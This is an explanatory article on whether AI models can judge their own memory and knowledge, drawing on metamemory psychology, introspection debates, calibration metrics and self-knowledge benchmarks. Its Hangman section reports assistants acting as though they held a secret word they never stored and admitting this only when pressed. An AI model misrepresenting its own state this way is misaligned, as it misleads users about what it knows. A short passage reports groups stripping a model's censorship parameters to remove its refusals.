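# Whether AI systems can know the limits of their own memory and learning

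## What a language model stores and what it can reach

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on such models, and people often ask them whether they know a subject, how recent their information is, or whether they remember last week's conversation. A system's self-model, which can be accurate or inaccurate, is whatever in it produces its statements and decisions about its own knowledge, abilities and situation.

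In a game of Hangman, an AI assistant can act as if it remembers a secret word when it has none. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial on 25 November 2025 with ChatGPT (running GPT-5.1), Gemini (Gemini 3) and Claude (Sonnet 4.5). Each assistant was asked to think of a secret word, print a row of blanks and take guesses. All three played along, even when the user asked whether the word contained an "A". But in the standard chat interface, a model receives only the visible conversation at each turn, without any hidden reasoning from the previous turn, so a word that was never written in the conversation is lost before the first guess. When the user then asked whether the word appeared anywhere in the conversation, all three eventually admitted that they held no fixed word.

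That demonstration was informal, so Baldelli and colleagues also measured the effect on four open-weight models, two from the GPT-OSS family and two from Qwen3. After four turns of a game, they copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch the model had to reveal its word. In each of the others it had to confirm or deny one of five candidates, all of which fitted the guesses so far. A host with a real word would confirm that word and reject the other four. The models did this in 2% to 12% of games on their own, and in 76% to 100% when the surrounding program made them keep a private note that was rewritten each turn and returned with the next message. The models could therefore play the game well enough, but without the note they behaved as if they had stored a word when they had nowhere to keep one.

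The same authors offer a proof that this is unavoidable. Suppose the visible letters fit both "cat" and "car" and the user guesses T. The correct reply depends on the secret word, but a model that sees only the conversation must draw its reply from the same probabilities in either case. The proof assumes that the secret could have been either word. It doesn't apply to a model that always derives the same word from the same opening, because the word would then be stored in the model's weights. The low scores suggest that the tested models don't do this.

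Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, ran a simpler version on 17 models from 2024 and early 2025. After a line in which the assistant said it had thought of a number from 1 to 10, they asked whether the number was 1, or 2, and so on, with 200 separate trials for each. If the model had actually chosen a number, the ten rates of "yes" should add up to 1, since "yes" is the correct answer to exactly one of the ten questions. Seven models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, denied every number, giving a total of 0. A total near 1 does not by itself show that a model had chosen a number. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o reached 1.085, but its total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20.

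These are errors about access, because the models acted as though they could reach something they could not. Errors about permission belong in the same group, as when an assistant offers to open a file that its operator has not allowed it to access. A self-model can also be wrong about what the model has read, such as whether the training text included a given book or when that text stops, and about what it has learned, meaning which questions it can answer and which habits training gave it. The two can easily differ. A model may have processed a whole book in training and still fail questions about it, or it may answer them well despite being trained only on reviews of it.

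### Where information can sit

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes between several things that people lump together as a chatbot's "memory". Parametric memory is what training left in the weights, the network's numerical parameters. Lin describes it as a lossy and biased compression of the training text. Contextual memory is the text in the context window, which is everything the model can process at one time. External memory consists of notes, profiles, logs and databases that the product stores outside the model and selectively copies into the context window. Tools such as web search provide further information, which also enters the context window as text.

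| Place | What it holds | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Parametric knowledge, skills and habits from training | Only in training |
| Context window | Instructions, the conversation so far, documents, tool results | With every message and every token of a reply |
| External memory | Saved notes, user profiles, logs, search indexes | When the user or the software adds, edits or deletes an entry |
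| Tools | Access to search engines, databases, files, programs | When someone connects or disconnects a tool; its results change with the outside world |

A conversation leaves no lasting change in a language model because of how the model produces text. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, p(next token | *c*, *W*), where *c* is the contents of the context window and *W* is the model's weights, and a sampling rule picks one token. *W* stays fixed during ordinary use, so a correction that a user makes on Monday can affect Tuesday's answer only if something from Monday is in Tuesday's *c*.

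The correction does work within Monday's conversation, which can look like learning. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025), a proposal for testing whether AI systems keep a stable identity, explains that this happens because the software resends the whole exchange with each new message. The effect ends once the correction is no longer in the context window, and it may fade earlier. *AI amnesia* (Kumari, 2026) reports an engineering blog's tests in which Claude Sonnet and GPT-5 became less consistent as the context filled up. A developer may also keep the logs and train on them, and the conversation can then alter the weights of a later version.

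Most products carry information from one conversation to the next by saving notes. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of memory in ChatGPT, reproduces a screenshot from January 2026 in which a user mentions a preference for work-life balance. The app displays "Updated saved memory" and stores the line "User prefers work-life balance", although the user had not asked it to save anything. Saving the line doesn't change the model's weights, but the app can give the model that line at the start of a later conversation. ChatGPT gained this feature in early 2024, and Gemini, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot followed, according to Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing*. An assistant can reproduce a note correctly and still be wrong about the user, because notes go out of date. The article gives the example of someone who mentioned marathon training,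 then tore a knee ligament, and may keep getting a runner's meal plans.

What a model can truthfully say about its memory therefore depends on the product it runs in. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes a logged chat in which the user asked about "our last convo" and the assistant answered that it could not remember. In another, a user explained that a laptop had died in the middle of an earlier conversation about physics, and the assistant offered to continue it. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants with memory, counts it as a fault when an assistant endorses invented shared memories, and rewards a polite explanation that it has no access to previous conversations. That explanation is accurate for a model with no memory feature, but false for a product that has just loaded a summary of last week's chat.

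Connecting a model to tools changes which questions it can answer without changing its weights, so a claim about what a model can answer is incomplete unless it specifies the tools. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 a day before its release on 18 November 2025, the model denied that the year was 2025. Its pre-training data ran only through 2024, and it had no internet connection. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model accepted the date once it could look things up. Lin cites GeneGPT, which connects the older model Codex to online genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark where models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

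Ordinary software connects a language model to external tools. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an LLM agent as a model plus a harness, the code that builds prompts, calls tools and keeps track of state. An engineer can add or remove a tool in an afternoon. The model has no information about the change unless the harness puts it in the context window or a tool call fails.

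### Where a model's statements about itself come from

Most of what a model's weights store comes from pre-training. The model assigns probabilities to the next token in text from a very large corpus, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Formally, training lowers the sum of −log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) over the corpus, where x_t is the token at position t. This objective does not directly reward the model for recording which document a fact came from, or that it read the document at all.

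This stage produces a model that continues documents but does not reliably behave as an assistant until it is post-trained. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on pairs of instructions and good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train it with a reward signal based on people's preferences between responses. Lin stresses that both procedures change the same weights that encode the model's knowledge, so post-training is not a filter that can be removed to reveal a neutral model.

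A refusal or an "I don't know" may come from a missing fact or from a trained habit, and readers can't tell which from the wording. For example, the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 avoids topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests partly because of its weights and partly because filters in the official app interrupt or overwrite its replies. Independent groups located and removed the parameters most associated with censorship, and Lin notes that these groups report that the modified versions answer such questions without refusing. This suggests that the refusals were not simply due to gaps in the model's knowledge. The model also has no information about what a filter does when it overwrites a finished reply.

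An assistant's statements about itself draw in part on pre-training text about AI systems. That text predates the model, so it mostly describes earlier ones. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) describe a user prompting GPT-3.5 to output the source code at its own web address. The model invented code that called a large language model with properties like its own. Ngo and colleagues take this as a sign that the training data contained enough information about OpenAI for a plausible guess. Such guesses become less accurate as AI systems change. For example, a model trained on articles from 2023 saying that chatbots forget everything between sessions may deny having a memory feature that it now has.

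Post-training examples can be more specific, because developers can include first-person answers that give the assistant's name, maker and abilities. These answers may be entirely correct on the day of training, but they cannot cover a tool that someone connects a year later. Developers can describe that tool in the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the product places in the context window before the user's first message.

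*AUGUSTUS* (2025), a paper on an assistant with long-term user memory, includes a system prompt that gives the model information about its own memory. According to the prompt, older AI systems lacked persistent memory, while newer ones "like yourself" have it. The prompt also names the functions for editing that memory. Anyone can check these useful facts against the software. But the same passage calls memory editing "a key part of what makes you a sentient person". The model can repeat this claim as easily as the function names, and a user who heard both from the assistant could not tell that only the function names describe something the developer built.

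None of these sources requires the model to inspect the state it describes. It can be right about itself the way a person can be right about their blood group after reading it on a card. Determining whether models also have privileged access, a way of knowing about oneself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks, requires separate evidence. A single answer is weak evidence because it is one sample from a distribution, and the next sample may differ.

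A model can also know facts about models without applying them to itself. Much of the safety literature concerns this ability to apply them, which is called situational awareness. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) defines a model as situationally aware if it knows facts about itself, can make inferences about its situation and acts on that knowledge. *Taken out of context* (2023) adds that the knowledge must be self-locating, and gives the example of a Brad Pitt who knows some facts about Brad Pitt but does not know that he is Brad Pitt. Similarly, a model could have a detailed description of how developers test models of its type but never apply it, because it does not know that the description refers to itself.

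Ngo and colleagues treat situational awareness as a matter of degree that can be tested through behaviour and is separate from awareness in the philosophical sense. They found that the March 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions about its architecture, training and similar topics. That shows factual knowledge, but their main concern is with systems that use such knowledge without being prompted. The Hangman hosts did badly at this: without a prompt, they went on hosting the game. When pressed, they could agree that there was no word, but the question had practically dictated the admission ("please admit that you don't actually 'have' the word").

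### Counting the errors

Most tests of self-knowledge compare the questions a model marks as known with the ones it answers correctly. In an invented example, a model marks each of 100 questions as known or unknown. The tester then makes it answer all 100, so that correct answers to questions it marked as unknown are also counted. It answers 60 correctly. It had marked 50 as known, and 45 of those are among the 60.

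The model is right on 45 of the 50 questions it claimed to know (90%) and on 15 of the 50 it disclaimed (30%), so its claims help predict whether it will answer correctly. The 5 wrong answers among the claimed questions are overclaims, and the 15 right answers among the disclaimed ones are underclaims. A published "overclaim rate" could be any of three figures, because the 5 overclaims are 5% of all the questions, 10% of the claims and 12.5% of the wrong answers.

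A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. If the model correctly answers 90% of the questions it claims to know and 30% of those it says it doesn't know, it would be perfectly calibrated within both groups if it stated 90% confidence on each question in the first group and 30% on each in the second.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Here the score is just the model's yes-or-no claim. The model claimed 45 of the 60 correct answers (0.75) and disclaimed 35 of the 40 wrong ones (0.875), so the score ranks about 65.6% of pairs correctly (0.75 × 0.875). Another 31.25% of pairs are ties, which contribute half their share, about 15.6%. The AUROC is therefore about 0.81, compared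 with 0.5 for guessing.

AUROC does not measure how confident the model is overall. Suppose the model states 70% and 10% where it earlier stated 90% and 30%. Its average confidence is now 40%, but it still gets 60% of its answers right, so it is underconfident. If it states 99% and 61% instead, its average confidence is 80% and it is overconfident. The answers are ranked in the same order in both cases, so the AUROC is still 0.81 even though the model is no longer calibrated.

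The claims themselves can shift too. All the invented models below answer the same 60 questions correctly.

| Model | Claims to know | Overclaims | Underclaims | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40 | 1 | 21 | 0.81 |
| Original | 50 | 5 | 15 | 0.81 |
| Bold | 65 | 11 | 6 | 0.81 |
| Claims everything | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0.50 |

An instruction to be careful might make the bold model behave like the cautious one. Its overclaims would fall from 11 to 1, which a user may well want, but its underclaims would rise from 6 to 21. It would be no better at telling the questions it can answer from those it can't.

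## What it would take to know one's own memory

Psychologists have long tested people's judgments about their own memory. They call these judgments, and how people use them, metamemory. The standard test comes from *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965). The experimenter asks a general-knowledge question, and anyone who can't answer says whether they would recognise the answer in a list. A "yes" is called a feeling of knowing. They then take a multiple-choice test on the same question. *Our Knowledge of Our Own Knowledge* (Koriat, 1995) gives the capital of Finland and Louis Armstrong's nickname as typical questions.

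Hart ran the test on groups of 22 and 16 people, and both groups predicted their later successes and failures fairly well. Koriat describes the correlations in such studies as modest but reliable. Even a modest correlation needs explaining, because these people had just tried and failed to recall the answer.

*Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) divides remembering between two levels. The object level learns and retrieves, and the meta-level holds a model of what the object level is doing. Information flows up to the meta-level in monitoring and back down in control, which can start, continue or end a search. A student monitors when she judges that she has learned a chapter, and exercises control when she closes the book as a result.

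Monitoring and control can each go wrong without the other. In one of Nelson's experiments, people who were told to study each item until they were certain of recalling it later recalled 49% of the items, which shows poor monitoring. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT models have also largely failed to forecast their own later memory performance. Marijuana seems to affect control instead. Nelson and Narens report that it makes people give more wrong answers without changing the number of right ones.

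Nelson and Narens also warn against trusting a self-report just because it is consistent. In their first experiments, people saw each number-word pair once and judged whether they would recognise it later. Their judgments stayed the same on a retest but barely predicted which pairs they recognised. Nelson and Narens eventually concluded that the pairs had never entered long-term memory firmly enough for anyone to monitor them.

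### Reading memory or inferring from what comes to mind

Hart proposed that people have a monitor that detects whether an answer is in memory before they start searching for it. A computer does something similar when it checks a directory for a file name without opening the file. Such a monitor would save people from searching their memory for things they never learned.

*How Do We Know That We Know?* (Koriat, 1993) argues that people judge whether they know an answer by trying to retrieve it, not by consulting a directory of what is in memory. The attempt brings up fragments such as a first letter, a rhyme or a related name. The more fragments come to mind, and the more easily they come, the stronger the feeling of knowing. People can't directly check whether the fragments are right, so wrong ones should strengthen the feeling too.

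To test this, Koriat showed 30 students 40 strings of four consonants, each for one second. After 18 seconds of naming colours, the students reported whatever letters they could remember, rated their chance of recognising the string from 0 to 100, and tried to pick it out of eight strings. The average rating rose from 17.9 when they reported no letters to 87.6 when they reported four. Among responses with the same number of correct letters, those with more wrong letters had higher ratings (a correlation of 0.76 across group averages) but worse recognition (−0.52). Twice, a student reported the whole string from the previous trial, getting all four letters wrong, and the average rating for those two responses was 90.

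Wrong letters shouldn't affect a monitor that detects the stored string, so their effect on the ratings is good evidence against the directory. The ratings were still accurate overall, because 88.8% of the letters students reported were correct. When most of what comes to mind is right, the amount that comes to mind is a good guide. Koriat had earlier asked people to match foreign words with their translations, and included many items on which most people chose the wrong answer. On those items, higher confidence went with more errors.

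General-knowledge questions are less artificial than strings of consonants, but they give a similar result. According to *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing* (1995), the feeling of knowing was stronger for questions that tended to bring some answer to mind, whether or not people could recognise the right one. The wording of a question matters too. *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (Koriat and Levy-Sadot, 2001) proposes a model in which familiarity with the question's terms affects the feeling first. Fragments of the answer contribute later, and only if the terms were familiar enough to prompt a search.

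People know something about their own memory that others can't see. Jameson, Nelson and colleagues (1993), in *The Feeling of Another Person's Knowing*, had 106 people predict which unanswered questions they would get right on a multiple-choice test. An observer who had watched each person try to answer also predicted that person's results, as did a judge who knew almost nothing about them. People's predictions about themselves were the most accurate, and the judges' were the least. This advantage over observers doesn't prove that people read their memory directly. It is compatible with Koriat's account, because a person can use half-remembered letters that they never say aloud.

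Patients with amnesia show that memory can fail while metamemory survives. Shimamura and Squire (1986), in *Memory and metamemory*, tested patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, patients receiving electroconvulsive therapy, four other people with amnesia, and a control group. Everyone ranked the questions they had failed to answer by how likely they thought they were to recognise the answer. Only the Korsakoff patients ranked them less accurately than the controls, and a second experiment with newly learned sentences gave the same result.

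Koriat holds that metamemory is inaccurate when memory is, and his claim concerns how much of what comes to mind is correct. Someone who remembers very little, but seldom anything false, could still have an accurate feeling of knowing. His claim is therefore compatible with the study's finding that some people have poor memory and normal metamemory. The study found no one with normal memory and poor metamemory.

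### Four routes to a true self-report

A language model could arrive at a true statement about itself by at least four routes:

- **Being told.** The statement comes from the system prompt or from examples in post-training.
- **Inferring from similar systems.** The model has read about language models in general and applies that to itself.
- **Judging by cues.** The question looks familiar, or an answer comes readily, as with Koriat's students.
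- **Access to the internal state.** Something in the network registers whether the fact is stored and passes this on to the report.

One correct answer can't show which route produced it, but the routes lead to different answers when a system's training or prompt changes. Suppose a hospital's assistant has never seen the hospital's own list of drug doses, and it correctly says so. A developer might then make one of three changes: train it on the full list, train it on text that repeats the drug names without the doses, or edit the system prompt to say that it knows the list. The table shows what the assistant would say about knowing the doses after each change if it relied on one route alone.

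| Route | Trained on the full list | Trained on the names only | Prompt edited, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being told | Denies | Denies | Claims |
| Inferring from similar systems | Denies | Denies | Denies |
| Judging by cues | Claims | Claims | Denies |
| Access to the internal state | Claims | Denies | Denies |

A real assistant probably mixes these routes, so its answers would be less clear-cut. The middle case is the most useful because it separates a sense of familiarity from a stored answer, as Koriat's wrong letters did. Researchers can also intervene inside the network, for example by injecting a concept into its activations and asking the model whether it notices anything.

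Cues can be elaborate. For example, a model can answer the same question several times and treat agreement among the answers as a sign that it knows. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, point out that a later theory of Koriat's similarly explains human confidence by the consistency of the candidate answers that come to mind. But anyone who can send the model questions can run the same check from outside.

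Access to its internal state can help a model only with questions about what its weights contain. Even a model with perfect knowledge of its own weights couldn't work out from them which tools, saved notes or files it can currently reach.

### The dispute over introspection

Introspection ordinarily means looking into one's own mind. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a deliberately light definition for language models: a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state to the report.

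Comșa and Shanahan first apply the criterion to a case that fails it. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a short poem about elephants and then described its creative process, which included having "read the poem aloud several times". The model could not have read anything aloud. Comșa and Shanahan think it was imitating the way human writers describe their work, so what happened inside the model had no relevant influence on the description.

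Their successful case concerns temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The network gives each possible next token *i* a score *z_i*, and the sampling software picks token *i* with probability proportional to exp(*z_i*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. At a low temperature the software nearly always picks one of the top-scoring tokens, but at a high one it often picks unlikely tokens and the text becomes strange. The model doesn't receive the value of *T*.

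When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one. They then asked it to write a sentence about elephants and judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH". The temperature influenced the answer through the sentence, so the report met their definition of introspection. They offered this as an illustration and did not measure how often the model was right.

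Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this definition is too broad. Suppose someone takes your temperature while you sleep and shows you the thermometer when you wake. You can now say correctly whether you have a fever, and your body heat caused the reading. But you haven't introspected, because anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer just as well.

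Their own definition therefore requires privileged access. A process counts as introspection if it gives information about the system's internal states more reliably than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation matters because an outsider with a copy of the weights could in principle compute anything the model computes. The process can still produce errors.

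In June 2025, Song and colleagues repeated the temperature test on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked for a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence, or just a sentence. The subject was elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*). Each model responded to every prompt three times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. All four nearly always answered "HIGH" after a crazy sentence and "LOW" after a factual one, whatever the actual setting. The models were judging the style of the sentence, which the prompt had determined.

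The researchers then tested whether a model could judge its own temperature setting better than other models could. They took sentences written at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5 and had all four models guess the setting from the prompt and the sentence. The models guessed no better than chance, and they did no better on their own sentences than on other models' sentences. The original self-reports were also no more accurate than other models' guesses.

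So the models failed the stricter test, and they also did badly by the lighter definition, because it too requires an accurate report. Comșa and Shanahan's examples may have worked because their prompt left the style open, so temperature had more influence on it.

The result is weaker evidence about whether models can tell what they know. The software applies the temperature after the network has computed its scores, so the setting affects the network only through the tokens that the software picks. A model might have an advantage because it could check whether a sentence consists of tokens it would itself have ranked highly, but the models showed no sign of doing this. Whether a fact is stored, by contrast, depends on the weights and affects the network's activations directly.

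Comșa and Shanahan reasonably reply to the thermometer case that some philosophers and psychologists doubt people have any privileged access to their own minds, and think we interpret ourselves with the same methods we use on others. If they are right, a definition that requires privileged access in a machine sets a standard that people can't meet. Steyvers and Peters, however, treat privileged access as what separates metacognition from working out what someone else is thinking. The experiment by Jameson and colleagues suggests that people do have some advantage, though perhaps only because they have cues that observers lack.

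The choice between the definitions depends on the purpose of the self-report. A user who asks whether an assistant knows a drug dose wants a true answer and doesn't need to care how the assistant reached it. A developer who wants to learn something that outside tests would miss needs the advantage that Song and colleagues describe. They acknowledge that larger models may have it after fine-tuning, and cite experiments in which fine-tuned models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did.

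### Whether training rewards an accurate self-model

According to one argument, accurate self-reports would be surprising in any language model, because pre-training rewards a model only for predicting text that people wrote. If a forum post contains "I don't know her birthday", the model is rewarded for predicting those words whether or not it knows the birthday. Comșa and Shanahan attribute the premise to a 2023 paper by the philosopher Robert Long, who starts by assuming that current self-reports are unreliable for this reason.

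The premise is right about the words but leaves out the probabilities behind them. Suppose the training text gives a stranger's birthday that the model hasn't learned. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 days, its loss is −log(1/365), or about 5.9. If it puts 99% on a single random day and spreads the rest evenly, its average loss is about 10.5. Training therefore rewards a model for being uncertain about what it hasn't learned. According to Comșa and Shanahan, Long himself argued that this ability to represent uncertainty is a rudimentary form of introspection.

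But pre-training doesn't reward the model for turning that uncertainty into an honest "I'm not sure". This fits Steyvers and Peters' report that studies consistently find token probabilities better than stated confidence at separating a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

The argument also doesn't show that models lack an ability just because training didn't reward it. In Koriat's account, people's feeling of knowing is accurate because memory mostly returns correct fragments, not because a separate mechanism makes it accurate. Something similar could happen in a language model. Post-training can also reward accurate self-reports directly. The argument is still a reason not to take a model's statements about itself on trust.

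*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) makes a different argument, about how developers grade their models. Most common benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average by guessing and 0 by admitting ignorance, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero.

The invented model claimed to know the answers to 50 of 100 questions. If it answers all 100, it scores 60 and gives 40 wrong answers. If it answers only the 50 it claims to know, it scores 45 and gives 5 wrong answers. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank the model higher if it guessed on the other 50.

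A penalty for wrong answers changes the ranking. If a wrong answer loses *k* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). Kalai and co-authors propose that the instructions state a confidence threshold *t* and that each wrong answer lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so that answering raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above *t*.

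| Cost of an error | Answering pays above | Score if it answers all 100 | Score if it answers only the 50 it claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 45 |
| 3/7 | 30% | 42.9 | 42.9 |
| 1 | 50% | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 75% | −60 | 30 |

The two strategies tie at 30% because that is the model's success rate on the questions it disclaims.

Scoring rules also affect what people report. Koriat's students earned a point for each correct letter but nothing on a trial if any letter was wrong. He added the rule because people in his exploratory trials tended to report either four letters or none.

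One reply to Kalai and co-authors is that their argument explains bluffing but not ignorance about oneself. A student who guesses on every question may still know which answers are guesses. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the grading rule affects control and could leave monitoring intact. This seems right, but the rule still does some harm to monitoring, because an accurate estimate of *p* can't raise a model's score when always answering is the best strategy. If wrong answers were penalized, a model could score higher by using that estimate to decide when to answer.

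A penalty may also just make a model more cautious, without making it better at judging what it knows. Varying the threshold would help detect this, since a model with a poor estimate of *p* could not adjust its answers well to each new threshold.

One could also fairly object that benchmarks are not training. The argument holds only if developers train or select models for high benchmark scores. Kalai and co-authors think they do, so they expect little from adding another hallucination test while the main leaderboards keep the old scoring rule. Changing the leaderboards might not be enough either. Steyvers and Peters note that the people whose preferences guide post-training tend to give lower ratings to answers that express uncertainty, so a model could learn to sound sure even if every benchmark penalised errors.

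## Tests of whether models know which questions they can answer

A tester can compare a model's claims with its results by asking it to answer each question and, in a separate conversation, asking only whether it could answer. Small changes to this design can change what it measures. For example, if the tester asks about ability right after the model has answered, the model can judge that answer instead of having to judge its own ability or how hard the question looks.

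Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested judgments made both before and after answering. They worked at the AI company Anthropic, on models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. For judgments after answering, they showed the model its own answer and asked whether it was true or false. P(True) is the probability that the model gave to "true". For judgments before answering, they trained a small extra output on the network to predict from the question alone whether the model would get it right. This prediction is P(IK), for "I know". If a model answers a trivia question correctly in 18 of 30 attempts, its P(IK) for that question should be 0.6.

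P(True) can help reduce wrong answers, but it is weak evidence of self-knowledge. A model can check its own answer to a factual question, such as who was the first US president, just as it would check someone else's. In this experiment, the model couldn't tell whether it had written the answer, because nothing in the input marked which words were its own. The larger models still separated their right answers from their wrong ones, and did so better after seeing several of their other attempts at the same question.

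P(IK) is a model's estimate of the probability that it can answer a question, but Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that the model might only learn how hard questions are for anyone. To check, they compared two models of similar ability that had been trained on different text. Each predicted its own successes better than the other's, as one would expect from self-knowledge, but the difference was small. P(IK) also rose when the researchers added a relevant document or a correct hint to the context window, even though they had trained the model to estimate it only on questions without such additions. When they trained it on trivia and tested it on arithmetic or code, P(IK) still helped identify the questions the model could answer, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated.

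### How the answer format changes the result

The largest models in the same study were well calibrated when they chose between lettered options, but replacing an option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration. When no options are shown, a model has to split its probability between wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", so one wording can have a low probability even when most of the model's probability is on the same answer. Including solved examples in the prompt improved the calibration of P(True) but improved its AUROC much less.

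A model can also show what it knows through its decisions, without making any statement about itself. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, a research report on the forum LessWrong, describes a "Delegate Game" for 11 models, including GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model first answered a set of hard questions. It could then answer each question again or pass it to a teammate whose ability it had seen in an earlier round. The goal was to get as many correct answers as possible as a team. A model that knows which questions it would get wrong can raise the team's score by passing those on.

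Eight of the 11 models gained from delegating on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions that require reasoning, but only two gained on SimpleQA, which asks for short factual answers. It would be surprising if models were better at judging their own reasoning than their knowledge of facts, since people seem to find it easier to tell at a glance whether they know a fact. But the two sets also differ in format, so the researchers made a short-answer version of GPQA and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA. Several models that had not gained on the original SimpleQA gained on the multiple-choice version, and several that had gained on the original GPQA did not gain on the short-answer version.

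The format had less effect on the correlation between a model's choice to answer and whether it had been right the first time. This correlation was above zero for most models in all four sets but never exceeded 0.32. (The hypothetical model that chose to answer 50 of 100 questions would reach 0.61.) The gain in accuracy also depends on how willing a model is to delegate. Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too many questions, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated too few. In Nelson and Narens's terms, these models had some ability to monitor their knowledge but controlled their answers badly.

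Even 0.32 may overstate what the models know about themselves, because they can use surface features of a question, such as its length. After adjusting for several of these features, the researchers still found a link between knowledge and delegation in all four sets for five models. Features they did not measure could explain part of the remaining link.

### Questions nobody can answer

Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested models on a different kind of unknown, questions with no definite answer. One example is what the fastest form of transport will be in 2050. They collected 1,032 questions from sites such as Quora that three reviewers agreed were of this kind, and mixed them with 2,337 questions answerable from Wikipedia. A program counted a response as uncertain if it was similar enough to any phrase on a list of uncertain phrases.

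The measure was the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the share of uncertain responses that came on unanswerable questions and the share of unanswerable questions that received an uncertain response. It is low if either share is low. GPT-4 scored 75.47% on a sample of 100 questions, and two human volunteers averaged 84.93%. A model that expressed uncertainty about every question in the full set would score about 47%. Across the 20 models tested, larger models and models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher. Adding instructions and examples to the prompt improved the largest GPT-3 model's score by 27.96%.

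These scores are weak evidence of whether a model knows its own limits. A model can learn from its training text that nobody can predict what transport will be like in 2050, without having any information about what its own weights contain. Some of the labels are also doubtful. One question labelled "unanswerable" is about how long 24 dollars will last a boy who spends either 3 or 5 dollars a week. It can be answered, since the money lasts eight weeks at the lower rate and just under five at the higher.

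The larger problem is how the test scored answerable questions. GPT-4 answered only 42.64% of them correctly, but the scoring did not penalize confident wrong answers and counted an honest "I don't know" as a mistake. If GPT-4 had known its own limits perfectly, and had expressed uncertainty about exactly the unanswerable questions and those it would get wrong, its F1 on the full set would have been about 61%, well below its actual score.

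### Questions a particular model cannot answer

Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, used questions that a model should be unable to answer for a specific reason. Their set, EHQ-3000, has 750 questions of each of four kinds:

- questions about people, places, organisations or works that the researchers invented
- questions about events after the model's training data end
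- questions about real but obscure facts
- questions about a supplied document from which the researchers removed the answer

A test in August 2026 covered 14 models, without tools and with step-by-step reasoning turned off. In a separate turn, the models were asked for their confidence from 0 to 100. A program sorted the responses into refusals, hedged answers, unhedged correct answers and unhedged wrong answers. The "Epistemic Honesty Quotient" (EHQ) gives 30% weight to the share of responses that decline or hedge, 45% to the share that avoid an unhedged wrong answer, and 25% to calibration on unhedged answers.

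| Model | Declined or hedged | Avoided a flat wrong answer | Calibration | EHQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

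GPT-5.4-mini gave outright wrong answers to 63% of the questions, yet it had the second-best calibration of the 14 models. Its stated confidence was therefore a better guide to which answers to check than Claude 4.5 Haiku's, even though Haiku gave far fewer wrong answers. Across the panel, there was no reliable link between how often a model declined to answer and how well calibrated it was, although 14 models are too few to rule one out.

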